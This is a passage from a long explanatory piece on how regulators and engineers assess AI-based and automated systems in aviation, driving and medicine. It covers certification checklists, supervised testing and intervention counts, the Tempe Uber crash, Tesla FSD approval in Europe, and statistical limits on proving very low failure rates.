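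The case shows that a neural network can pass through the FAA's existing procedure. It is weaker evidence of how demanding that procedure is, because the published account gives no error rates or acceptance thresholds. It also can't show what the FAA would require of a system that steers the aircraft, where the pilot may have only seconds to notice a mistake.

### The FAA's objection to process lists

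The FAA's objection to ED-324's focus on the development process has some merit, because a company can document its data collection, hold every review and still produce a poor network. In meetings with industry, the FAA described six engineering characteristics that it expects applicants to turn into requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues list them, and the right-hand column below shows how they apply to the runway network.

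| Characteristic | Meaning | For the runway network |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data | Difference between estimated and true angle in labelled images |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Estimates by day, and what the network produces from a night image |
| Expected error | Statistical measure of error when the model makes predictions | Typical error on landings that developers did not use in training |
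| Level of confidence | Quantitative assessment of how good an output is | Statistical range around the estimated angle |
| Sensitivity | Change in the output after a small change in the input | Shift in the estimate when the camera tilts by one degree |
| Data completeness | Coverage of all valid input values by the data | Images for every permitted combination of light, weather and speed |

These characteristics are closer to what a passenger cares about than a record of meetings is. They also let an authority compare networks that different companies built by different methods. But the list contains no thresholds, so each applicant still has to negotiate how much error or sensitivity is acceptable. An applicant also cannot measure every output outside the ODD, because the possible inputs there are practically unlimited.

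EASA's list overlaps with much of the FAA's. Its objectives require measures of stability and robustness, complete data and the numerical bound in LM-04. EASA also examines the frozen model that will run on the aircraft. The two agencies differ mainly in emphasis, but this affects how a company spends its money. An applicant seeking approval from both may have to produce a detailed development record for EASA and a separate set of model measurements for the FAA.

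Measurements of the finished model can miss errors that a process check would find. Suppose the equipment used to label the runway images records every angle half a degree too high. The network learns the error from the training labels. The test labels contain it too, so the network gets excellent scores for precision and expected error. A reviewer who asks when the equipment was last calibrated could discover the fault without testing the network.

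Before this dispute, researchers and regulators, including people from NASA and the FAA, had worked out three "overarching properties" for judging software, as an alternative to long lists of objectives. The developers must have understood what the system should do, the system must do it in foreseeable conditions, and anything extra in the system must have no unacceptable effect. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) discuss these properties in the context of airborne machine learning in *ML meets aerospace*. The third property is especially difficult to show for a neural network, because no one can identify which weights do something extra.

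### An audit catalogue from TÜV Austria

TÜV Austria, a private testing and certification company, combines process checks with a test of the finished model. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes a catalogue that the company has developed with Johannes Kepler University Linz since 2019. Its three parts cover secure software development, functional requirements, and ethics and data privacy. Auditors have used it on several AI systems in production.

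The functional part starts with a statistical definition of the application domain, which includes the permitted ranges of inputs and how often different inputs occur. The developer sets minimum performance requirements that reflect the risk, and the model must meet them on independent samples from that domain. Auditors also examine the team's competence, the data collection and the arrangements for monitoring the system after release.

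For a camera that stops a press, the definition might specify how often workers wear gloves and how bright the factory is. The camera might be required to miss at most one hand in ten thousand. The auditor would need pictures sampled independently from the factories where customers will use the press. If the developer supplied only pictures from its own well-lit workshop, the model could fail to qualify even with a perfect score.

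In their audits, Schweighofer and colleagues repeatedly found data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into development, as with the neighbouring runway pictures. They also found inadequate definitions of the domain, neglected biases and missing controls for changes in the data after release. They don't report how often each problem occurred, and several of them work for companies that sell these audits. Even so, these are ordinary mistakes that a developer can overlook when a system has a good test score.

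The method works only if someone can obtain independent samples from the real domain. This is manageable for a machine used in a few known factories. But for an aircraft that will land at hundreds of airports over twenty years, nobody can sample the later years in advance, so the approval has to rely on the assumption that they will resemble the earlier ones.

### Valid signatures on a wrong assumption

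The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a certified function can fail because its checklist relied on a wrong assumption. The aircraft's flight control software contained no machine learning. One function, MCAS, moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing's hazard analysis rated unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic.

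The rating depended on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within a few seconds. FAA guidance at the time allowed such assumptions. Boeing tested the unwanted stabiliser movement in a simulator, but did not simulate the failed sensor that could cause it. A failed sensor would also set off warnings, including a shaking control column and messages about airspeed and altitude. The assessment based on this rating accepted a design in which MCAS relied on one sensor at a time.

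In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings activated MCAS repeatedly on two aircraft. The crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Congressional investigators later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the same kind of failure in a simulator in 2012 and judged the outcome catastrophic. The software had followed its requirements, so checking the code against them more thoroughly would not have prevented the crashes.

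Applicants for AI approvals make similar assumptions about people. Werner and colleagues studied collision-avoidance networks built on the assumption that pilots react instantly, a simplification made for research. The Collins adviser belongs at level D only if pilots notice and reject bad advice. Because the assurance level determines how many objectives apply, an optimistic assumption about the pilot can remove dozens of checks before anyone examines the network. A checklist can require evidence for the assumption, such as simulator trials with the full set of warnings, but someone has to recognise that it is an assumption.

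### The case for lists

Checklists are best at preventing omissions. Engineers under deadline pressure tend to work on the parts of a system that interest them, and few are eager to check whether the same landings appear in both the training and test data. If that item stays open until someone supplies the evidence, they have to check. The problems that TÜV Austria's auditors found are omissions that a checklist can catch, because asking whether a domain definition or a drift control exists takes much less insight than predicting how a network will fail.

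Checklists also establish who is responsible. For each objective, the records show who did the work, who checked it and what they relied on. After the 737 MAX crashes, investigators could trace the accidents to a particular hazard rating and the assumption about pilot response behind it. Without such records, they would have found it harder to tell a faulty assumption from a coding error, and regulators would have known less about what to correct in the guidance. This benefit is limited if the person signing works for the applicant and fears the consequences of refusing.

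A common list also makes reviews comparable. An FAA specialist who moves from one company's DO-178C project to another's finds the same objectives and kinds of document, so they can notice when one company's evidence is unusually thin. EASA accepts the same standard, so each agency can more easily rely on the other's findings. Issue papers for single projects lack this advantage, because the next applicant may have to negotiate the evidence again. Bezzecchi and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators publish more detailed policy papers for common uses of AI while ED-324 remains unfinished.

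## Testing under human supervision

Much of the evidence on a checklist comes from tests, and some of the most informative tests are too risky to run unattended. In supervised testing, a company runs the AI controller on real or simulated equipment while a person watches and can take over. (This is unrelated to supervised learning, which means training a model on labelled examples.) Engineers call each takeover an intervention. Supervision lets them discover dangerous behaviour with fewer accidents. But the results reflect the performance of the controller and the person together, so engineers have to estimate the person's contribution to know how the controller would perform alone.

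### From simulator to supervised operation

Developers usually work through five stages, and each stage replaces something artificial with something real.

| Stage | What is real | What engineers measure | What they should show before moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The controller's software | Errors and near misses in thousands of cases | The controller meets its requirements across the ODD, and the simulator is credible |
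| Hardware connected to a simulator | The on-board computer, sensors and actuators as well | Delays, and responses to failed parts | The controller behaves as it did on the development computer, and failure warnings work |
| Closed site | The whole vehicle or machine | Paths, stopping distances and takeovers | The controller handles staged hazards, and the supervisor can always override it |
| Silent running | Everything except control, which stays with a human | Differences between the controller's commands and the human's actions | Engineers can explain the differences and have fixed the dangerous ones |
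| Supervised operation | Everything, including control | Interventions, near misses and accidents | Dangerous behaviour is rare enough without the supervisor |

Published rules seldom attach numbers to the last column, so the thresholds are often the company's own.

For the runway system, a simulator can run thousands of landings with crosswinds, worn markings and failed cameras. Testers record how far the aircraft strays from the centre line, even on landings that end safely, because a controller that keeps the aircraft on the runway by only half a metre has little margin. They then connect the real flight computer to the simulator and look for delays. An aircraft rolling at 60 metres per second travels six metres before a correction that is a tenth of a second late takes effect. Engineers can also unplug a camera at this stage and check that the warning appears.

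On a closed site, testers stage hazards with dummies and obstacles. They also trigger faults to find out whether the supervisor can take over at every speed. This is the most important result from the site because all later testing relies on that ability.

During silent running, often called shadow mode, the controller receives live sensor data and calculates commands, but a human operates the equipment. This is safe and produces a lot of data, but it doesn't test how the controller handles the consequences of its own commands. For example, if a network steering an aircraft by camera made a half-degree heading error for ten seconds, the aircraft would end up about five metres off the centre line. In silent running, the pilot keeps the aircraft near the line, so the network only receives pictures taken from there. Engineers would learn that it makes the half-degree error, but not whether it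 can recover from being five metres off.

Engineers can answer that question in real conditions only through supervised operation. If they change the software to fix problems they find during it, they have to repeat at least the earlier tests that the change could affect.

### Whether the simulator is credible

A pass in simulation is evidence only if the simulator predicts what the real equipment would do. Under guidelines from the United Nations working group on automated driving, assessors should examine five properties of a simulator: what it can represent, how closely it reproduces real measurements, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the test.

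Most of the work goes into comparing the simulator with reality, which engineers do by recreating real test runs in the simulator. Suppose a simulated car brakes from 50 km/h at 8 metres per second squared and stops in 12 metres. On the wet test track, the real car brakes at only 6 metres per second squared and needs 16 metres. It would hit a pedestrian who was 14 metres ahead when the brakes engaged, even though the simulated car would stop in time. Engineers can correct the friction value, but then they need fresh track runs to check the corrected simulator, for the same reason that developers keep test data separate from training data. Before comparing any results, they should decide how large a difference they will accept.

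Cameras make the comparison harder. A rendered street may look realistic to a person but lack the lens flare or sensor noise that causes a network to make errors. A better test is to photograph a real scene, render the same scene, and compare the network's errors on the two images. If the network misses 2% of pedestrians in the photographs and 0.5% in the renderings, the simulator understates its miss rate by a factor of four. The runway network's simulated images alone are not enough to make this comparison.

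Even a careful comparison between a simulator and real tests covers only conditions that someone has produced in reality. Developers want simulators mainly for cases that are too dangerous or rare to stage, so they have little or no real data to check those predictions against. A simulator that accurately predicts stopping distances at 30, 50 and 70 km/h is probably accurate at 60 km/h, but its prediction for a tyre bursting on ice at 110 km/h depends on physics that those tests didn't cover.

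### What an intervention count measures

Suppose a system acts dangerously once per 1,000 hours, the supervisor catches 99% of these acts, and every act the supervisor misses causes an accident. The accident rate in the test is then

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000 per hour.

Without the supervisor, the accident rate would be one per 1,000 hours, a hundred times higher. In a supervised test of 10,000 hours, the team would expect about ten dangerous acts but would have roughly a 90% chance of seeing no accident. A manager who looked only at the accident record would then conclude that the system was ready.

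The accident record can also hide improvements in the controller. Suppose engineers improve it until it acts dangerously once per 10,000 hours, a tenth as often as before. The supervisor then has less to do and may pay less attention. If the supervisor catches only 90% of the dangerous actions, the test will still show one accident per 100,000 hours.

Interventions are therefore the more informative record, but the raw count includes cases where a cautious supervisor takes over in a situation that the system would have handled. If that happens once per 100 hours, the same 10,000-hour test yields about 110 interventions, of which only ten prevented an accident. The count also leaves out dangerous acts that the supervisor did not notice and that by luck caused no harm.

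Intervention totals alone are weak evidence of how good a system is. In their 2019 reports to California's motor vehicle department, Baidu listed six interventions in about 108,000 miles, or one per 18,050 miles, and Waymo listed 110 in 1.45 million miles, or one per 13,219. These figures don't establish that Baidu had the better system, because the companies drove on different roads, gave their drivers different instructions, and had some freedom in deciding which events to report. A company can reduce its interventions by choosing easy streets or, worse, by telling its drivers to wait longer before they take over, which makes the test more dangerous.

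A count of zero interventions is also easy to overrate. The US defence research agency DARPA let AI controllers fly a modified F-16 on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, including some dogfights against a crewed F-16. DARPA reported that the safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights. But if the flights totalled about 30 hours, a system that acted dangerously once per 1,000 hours on average would still have had a 97% chance of completing them without doing so.

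### Replaying interventions

Engineers replay interventions in a simulator to find out which were necessary. They rebuild the scene from the recorded positions and speeds, start the controller just before the supervisor took over, and let it continue. If the simulated vehicle hits something, they count the intervention as having prevented a collision. They can also estimate how severe the collision would have been from the speed and angle of impact.

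Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, applied this method to 6.1 million miles of automated driving in Arizona, nearly all of it with trained operators on board. They counted 47 contacts with other vehicles, people or objects, of which 18 really happened and 29 occurred only in the replays. The real contacts alone come to 3.0 per million miles, and including those from the replays raises the rate to 7.7. The researchers worked for Waymo, but they published a result that made the company's record look worse than a plain accident count would have.

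The first source of error in the replay is its prediction of how other people would have reacted. After the intervention, the recording shows how pedestrians and drivers reacted to a car under human control. In the replay the car does something else, so the simulator has to predict their reactions. Assuming that every other driver brakes within a second removes many collisions from the results, while assuming that nobody reacts adds collisions that a normal driver would have avoided. Analysts can run each case under several assumptions and report the range, but nobody can check any single result, because the event didn't happen.

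The recorded sensor data also stops matching the simulation once the simulated car leaves the real car's path, so the simulator has to render new camera views or give the controller an idealised list of nearby objects. An idealised list removes the perception errors that may have caused the intervention. Some failures are never replayed because the supervisor missed them and no accident followed. Teams can look for these by searching the recordings for close passes and hard braking.

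### How well people supervise

The 99% in the example was an assumption, and research on attention gives reasons to doubt it. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, had people spend two hours watching a pointer move in small steps around a blank dial and asked them to report the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour.

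That task was duller than watching a car or an aircraft. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) used a task closer to those in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Their subjects steered and managed fuel by hand in a simplified flight simulation, while an automatic system watched the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. People noticed only 33% of the misses when the automation's reliability stayed constant, compared with 82% when it kept changing. In a second experiment, people who only had to watch the gauges detected the misses very well. Constant reliability therefore seems to make supervisors worse at noticing the automation's misses, particularly when they have other work.

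Ordinary drivers show a similar drift. In *Disengagement from Driving when Using Automation during a 4-Week Field Trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) lent 20 volunteers cars with partial automation for a month. Drivers whose car controlled both steering and speed were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the start. Only ten people drove that car, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a test lasting one afternoon would not have detected it.

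A supervisor who is watching the road may still fail to prevent a crash. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a car that drove itself almost perfectly around a test track for about half an hour. The car in front then changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a large bag, and the automation did nothing. Twenty-one of the 76 drivers crashed even though they were looking at the object, so a camera that tracks gaze would have rated them as attentive. Some of them had evidently expected the car to deal with the object.

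However, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (Fridman, Brown and colleagues, 2019) found that drivers can stay alert enough to supervise an automated system. It examined about 18,900 occasions on which Tesla owners switched off Autopilot, drawn from roughly 112,000 miles of driving with it, and found that the drivers handled the difficult ones. Autopilot needed frequent correction, which probably kept them awake. They had also volunteered to have cameras in their cars. The study suggests that supervision can work while a system is mediocre, but it is weaker evidence about a system that needs help once a year.

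### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the program discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it did not detect that she was crossing the car's path. Its design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing the road outside a marked crossing. The software identified the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action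 to prevent braking for false alarms, and expected the operator to step in. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

The operator, alone in the car, had been looking down at a video on her phone. She looked up about a second before the collision and braked after it. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or reduced the impact. The car was about 110 metres from Herzberg when its sensors first detected her, and a car braking from 44 mph at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 28 metres.

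The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and also blamed Uber's supervision arrangements. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one in late 2017. The cars had cameras facing the operator, but managers rarely checked the recordings. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with those features active. The car avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three.

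The company's engineers had treated the operator as a safety device without measuring how reliably she or any of her colleagues performed. They could have measured this by, for example, reviewing the cabin video or staging faults on a closed track late in a shift. A test programme that relies on operators catching 99% of faults needs evidence that they can do so, as much as it needs evidence about the sensors.

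### Licensing a machine like a driver

People also learn dangerous work under supervision, and an examiner then decides whether they may do it alone. Cummings (2019) proposes in *Adaptation of Human Licensing Examinations to the Certification of Autonomous Systems* that authorities examine machines in a similar way. She compares how the United States licenses drivers and pilots. Both must pass a physical fitness check (mostly eyesight for drivers), a knowledge test and a practical test, but the versions for pilots are much more demanding and include simulated emergencies.

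On this model, a self-driving car would first have to show that its sensors can detect objects at given distances in darkness, glare and rain. The knowledge test would cover traffic rules and the limits of the car's operational design domain (ODD). An examiner would then give it a practical test with surprises, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light or a sensor failing at speed. An outsider would set the problems and could refuse the licence, and the public would understand what the car had passed. The proposal also answers part of the FAA's complaint about process lists, because an examination tests the finished product.

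The difficulty is that a human examination needs to test very little. A road test often lasts less than half an hour because the examiner can reasonably assume abilities it doesn't test. An eighteen-year-old who stops for a pedestrian in a red coat will also stop for one in a blue coat, or one pushing a bicycle, because the candidate has spent a lifetime recognising people. The examiner checks that this general ability extends to handling a car and obeying signs. Authorities also have decades of accident records for people who passed the same test, so they know roughly how safely those who pass will drive.

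The abilities that a driving test presumes in humans can't be presumed in a network, which might pass every item on the test and still lack one of them. Uber's software detected Herzberg but failed to keep track of her as one person moving across the road, a mistake that driving examiners have never needed to look for. An examiner would have to test the presumed abilities directly, using pedestrians with varied clothing and postures in different light. The examination would then face a problem similar to ODD coverage, with its billions of combinations.

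AI systems are easier to test than people in some ways. An examiner can test one for thousands of hours, replay a scene with a single detail changed, and apply the result to every identical copy. The test questions would have to stay secret, because developers could otherwise train the system on them. The system would also need to be retested after each significant software update, whereas a human driver can keep the same licence for decades.

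A licensing examination is therefore more useful for rejecting machines than for approving them. An afternoon of testing can show that a car can't respond to a police officer's signals, and such a car shouldn't be on the road alone. A pass doesn't prove that a machine has the presumed abilities, so an authority still needs other evidence of them.

### China's tests before sale

China has approved a national safety standard for vehicles at automation levels 3 and 4 that takes effect on 1 July 2027. At level 3, the car drives itself in stated conditions, but a person must take over when prompted. At level 4, it needs no human backup within those conditions. Motorpage, a Russian motoring site, reports that the system must be as safe as an attentive and skilled driver and must not create unreasonable risks for its passengers or other road users. Third-party certification bodies will check compliance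 with site, road and virtual tests.

This combination uses the stages well. Virtual tests cover many cases, site tests can show whether the simulator is credible, and road tests expose the system to events that nobody planned. An outside body is also less tempted than the manufacturer to choose easy streets. But any supervisor present during the road tests affects the result, so the body will need a way to judge what would have happened without one.

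An "attentive and skilled driver" is a stricter benchmark than the average driver, who is sometimes tired or drunk. To apply it, the tester must decide what such a driver would do in each scenario, such as how soon they would brake for a child near the kerb. This is feasible for a list of staged scenarios but harder for ordinary traffic, because accident statistics don't record which drivers were attentive and skilled.

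At level 3, some human supervision remains after approval. Motorpage says these cars must be able to hand control to the driver at once. The driver may legitimately have been doing something else until then, so the research on attentive supervisors probably overestimates how well the handover will go.

### Tesla's system in the Netherlands

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD Supervised on 10 April 2026. The system steers, brakes and accelerates on most roads, and the driver may take their hands off the wheel but must watch the road and stay ready to intervene. RDW stresses that the car is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible. Sensors check where the driver is looking and whether their hands are free. If the driver keeps failing to pay attention, the system warns them and then becomes temporarily unavailable.

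According to Electrek (2026), the test programme included more than 1.6 million kilometres on EU roads, 13,000 rides with customers on board and 4,500 scenarios on test tracks, along with documents covering more than 400 requirements. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published in June, says the authority also ran over 1,000 tests of its own in more than 3,000 hours, on tracks and public roads and in extreme weather. It says the authority also checked Tesla's statistics and compared cars that used the system with recent Teslas that lacked it.

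This is the right kind of comparison for a product sold as driver assistance, because the driver and the system will be on the road together. But the comparison depends on who was driving. The Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026) says test permits in Finland allowed Tesla's own drivers to try the system. If the other European test cars also had company drivers, the comparison was between trained people who knew they were in a test and ordinary owners. RDW hasn't published the data, and it says the approval process involves commercially sensitive information.

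In April the RDW called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" because it strictly monitors the driver, but in June the RDW described it as "at least as safe".

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety campaign group, doubts that the evidence supports either version. ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) asked for data on reaction times with hands off the wheel, details of any night tests, and an account of how RDW had assessed overreliance after weeks or months of use. It cited US research that found no convincing evidence that assisted driving prevents crashes that automatic braking and lane-keeping don't already prevent. A second letter, ETSC's *Tesla "FSD (Supervised)"* (2026), urged other governments to withhold recognition until someone independent of Tesla had publicly answered ETSC's questions. Those questions concerned,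 among other things, two US investigations, one into the American version running red lights and the other into its failure to warn drivers when its cameras are impaired. They also concerned the NTSB's finding in March that overreliance on driver assistance had contributed to two fatal crashes. In response to the American evidence, RDW says that European cars use different software.

ETSC's question about months of use is the strongest of these objections, given what Reagan and colleagues observed after four weeks. RDW reported in June that nearly 40,000 cars had covered about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without "relevant incidents", a term it didn't define. That is about 600 kilometres per car, or a few weeks of normal driving, so most owners were still getting used to the system. RDW has at least arranged to get later data, since Tesla must for now report monthly instead of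 yearly.

Traficom describes the driver's monitoring and intervention as the system's "primary means of risk management". To intervene, a driver whose hands are in their lap first has to reach for a wheel that may be turning, while still watching the traffic. The agency also says that the system reacts faster than a person in some situations, so the driver has to anticipate mistakes instead of responding to them. This is difficult because the driver must first learn what kinds of mistakes the system makes. Traficom's overall view is still positive, and it notes that the system often makes safer decisions than a human driver.

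Other governments have mostly followed the Dutch. In *Tesla's driver-assist system wins provisional approval ahead of EU-wide vote*, Cook counts Italy as the twelfth European country to allow the system and lists Finland among the others. Cook also reports that Tesla now lets drivers set the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 10%, down from 50%. RDW has approved a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving. France chose to test two cars itself, according to Fakti.bg's *EU postpones discussion on Tesla's Autopilot*. Approval for the whole EU needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states with 65% of the population, and the committee was due to discuss it on 15 December 2026.

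The vote affects more than one company. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026) explains that an authorisation would oblige the European Commission to start changing the general rules. Traficom expects that change to open the technology to all manufacturers after about two years. Results from one system with one kind of driver monitoring would then help to justify other systems that nobody has tested yet.

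### "L-plates" for medical AI

In the Dutch case the supervisor is a permanent part of the product, whereas a British proposal for medical AI uses supervision as a probation period. Few medical AI systems move equipment, but many directly shape what a doctor does. In September 2026, an independent commission set up by the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, recommended "staged authorisations", which it compared to the L-plates on learner drivers' cars. According to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), hospitals would use new models under close supervision and tight limits, and the models would need to show good results in real use before getting fuller authorisation.

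HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that models could be used first by healthcare providers that have shown they are ready for AI, under extra risk controls, while evidence is gathered for full approval. The commission also applied the licensing analogy to more autonomous systems. Minutes quoted by Patient Safety Learning record its advice that deployment should mirror "human professional style progression", with AI agents proving themselves before taking on riskier work.

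The case for the plan is that tests before approval miss too much. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, on a scheme in which companies try out medical AI with the regulator, concludes that controlled testing alone doesn't sufficiently reproduce real-world performance. Restricting a new model to a few prepared hospitals also limits the harm if it performs badly, whereas a nationwide software release has no such limit in its first weeks. The government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations on 6 October, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026), but Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) notes that this doesn't immediately change the law.

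The MHRA's announcement doesn't give the error rate or the number of cases a model would need for fuller authorisation. Those numbers will be harder to obtain than they are for a car. A driving instructor finds out within seconds that braking was necessary, but a doctor who accepts an AI's reading of a scan may not learn for a year that it missed a tumour. Until then, the hospital would record the case as needing no correction. If doctors agree with the model because they have come to trust it, the intervention rate falls and the model appears to improve.

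Hospitals could guard against this by having doctors record their own opinion on a sample of cases before they see the model's output. Comparing those opinions with the output would measure the model separately from its supervisor, as silent running does for a vehicle. Recording opinions would take up doctors' time, which the technology is supposed to save, so a hospital under pressure would be tempted to drop the practice as soon as the results looked good.

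## How much testing is enough

The number of test hours an applicant needs depends on the failure rate it wants to claim and on how much risk of a mistaken approval the authority will accept. The calculation is simple if the system never fails during the test. The required hours are manageable for an assistant that suggests cruising altitudes, but far too many to run in practice for a controller that steers an airliner.

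### The failure-free bound

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of r per hour, and each failure is independent of the others. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−rT). The tester wants T to be long enough that a system with a rate of r or worse would have at most a 5% chance of completing the test:

e^(−rT) ≤ 0.05, so rT ≥ ln 20 ≈ 3, so T ≥ 3/r.

Engineers call this a 95% confidence bound. It means that at most one in twenty systems with an unacceptable failure rate would pass. It doesn't mean that a system that passes has a 95% probability of being safe, because the formula doesn't account for how many bad systems companies submit.

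To claim a failure rate below one per million hours, an applicant needs about 3 million hours of testing without a failure, or 342 years on one machine. A rate below one per billion hours requires about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years. The table applies the formula to aviation's assurance levels.

| Level | Target rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 100 machines running day and night |
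|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 hours |
| C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4 months |
| B | 1 in 10,000,000 | 30 million | 34 years |
| A | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

Testing alone could therefore support a level D claim within days and a level C claim within months, provided the test conditions resemble those in service. This is another reason for regulators to start with less critical functions.

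A single failure makes the test longer. If the system fails at a rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing at most one failure in T hours is e^(−rT)(1 + rT), which falls to 5% when T is about 4.7/r. Supporting a claim of one failure per million hours then takes 4.7 million hours of testing instead of 3 million, and with two failures it takes 6.3 million. The team has to decide in advance how many failures it will allow. If it plans for none but extends the test to 4.7 million hours after seeing one, a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit gets two chances to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

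The test also rejects many systems that meet the limit. A system that fails half as often as the limit has only a 22% chance of completing 3/r hours without failure, and one that fails a tenth as often has a 74% chance. An applicant that wants to be fairly sure of passing must therefore build a system much safer than the limit requires.

### Why airliner targets are out of reach

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) at NASA considered an aviation requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, which is ten times stricter than one per billion hours. At that rate, the average time to a single failure would be 1.14 million years with one unit on test, or 114 years with 10,000. They also noted that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

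Running tests faster than real time helps only with systems that make decisions infrequently. If a program makes one decision a day and a computer can test each decision in a tenth of a second, meeting the same requirement takes 1.3 years. A flight control program handles ten or more inputs per second, so testing it at a tenth of a second per input takes at least as long as flying. Testing also requires checking whether each output was right, which can take longer than producing it.

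Cheap computing has weakened part of this argument since 1993. A company with 100,000 simulators, each running at ten times real speed, could log 3 billion hours in about four months. But those hours only show how the system behaves in the simulator. If the simulator leaves out something that makes the real system fail once in 10 million hours, the failure rate inferred from a clean record will be too low by a factor of 100, and more hours in the same simulator won't correct it.

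Another approach is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six experimental programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as testers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) reports the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the system's estimated average time between failures. After 130, it was 70 times the estimated average. Returns diminish because testers find and fix the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the remaining faults take longer to find.

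Redundancy doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose three separately written programs each fail once in 10,000 hours, and the system fails only if two of them fail together. If the failures are independent, the system's failure rate is about 3 in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli point out that the true rate of joint failures might be one in 100,000 hours, and a year of testing would probably still show none. A team that assumed independence would then believe its system is over 300 times safer than it is. In the best-known experiment on this question, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Three runway networks trained on similar pictures have even more in common than programs written by separate teams.

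Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion. If an observer starts with no information about the failure rate, the chance that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failure will last another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a one-in-ten chance of lasting another 9,000. It would have to run for a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of lasting another billion.

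The requirement is hard to dismiss as excessive, though. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a system that fails once per billion hours has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems. Standards for industrial equipment contain the same tension. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, while conceding that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

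### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

Driverless cars have an easier target because they are compared with human drivers. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the failure-free formula to road deaths. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of driving in 2013, so a driverless car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take more than twelve years to cover that distance. If the car were only 20% safer than human drivers, confirming the difference would take about 5 billion miles, with about 43 deaths during the test.

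Waymo announced in July 2025 that its cars had driven 100 million miles without a human driver. At the 2013 fatality rate, human drivers would have been involved in about 1.1 deaths over that distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 34% chance of completing it without a death, so 100 million miles is too few to show whether driverless cars kill fewer people. It could reveal a much more dangerous fleet, because one ten times as deadly as human drivers would be expected to have about 11 deaths.

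Injuries are frequent enough to give a clearer answer. US drivers had about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013. If a driverless fleet had 38 over the same distance, the 95% upper bound on its rate would be about 50, well below the human figure. Measuring the rate of minor collisions takes even less driving. Schwall and colleagues counted 18 real contacts in 6.1 million miles of Waymo's test driving, which puts the rate between roughly 1.7 and 4.7 per million miles. That distance is too short to compare death rates, since human drivers would have had only 0.07 deaths over it.

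National crash figures include rural roads, motorways, old cars and drunk drivers, while a robotaxi company chooses its cities and can suspend service in bad weather. A fair benchmark would use human crashes on the same streets at the same times. People also leave many small collisions unreported, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. To check these adjustments, an outside analyst needs the company's crash reports and its mileage by street, time of day and software version.

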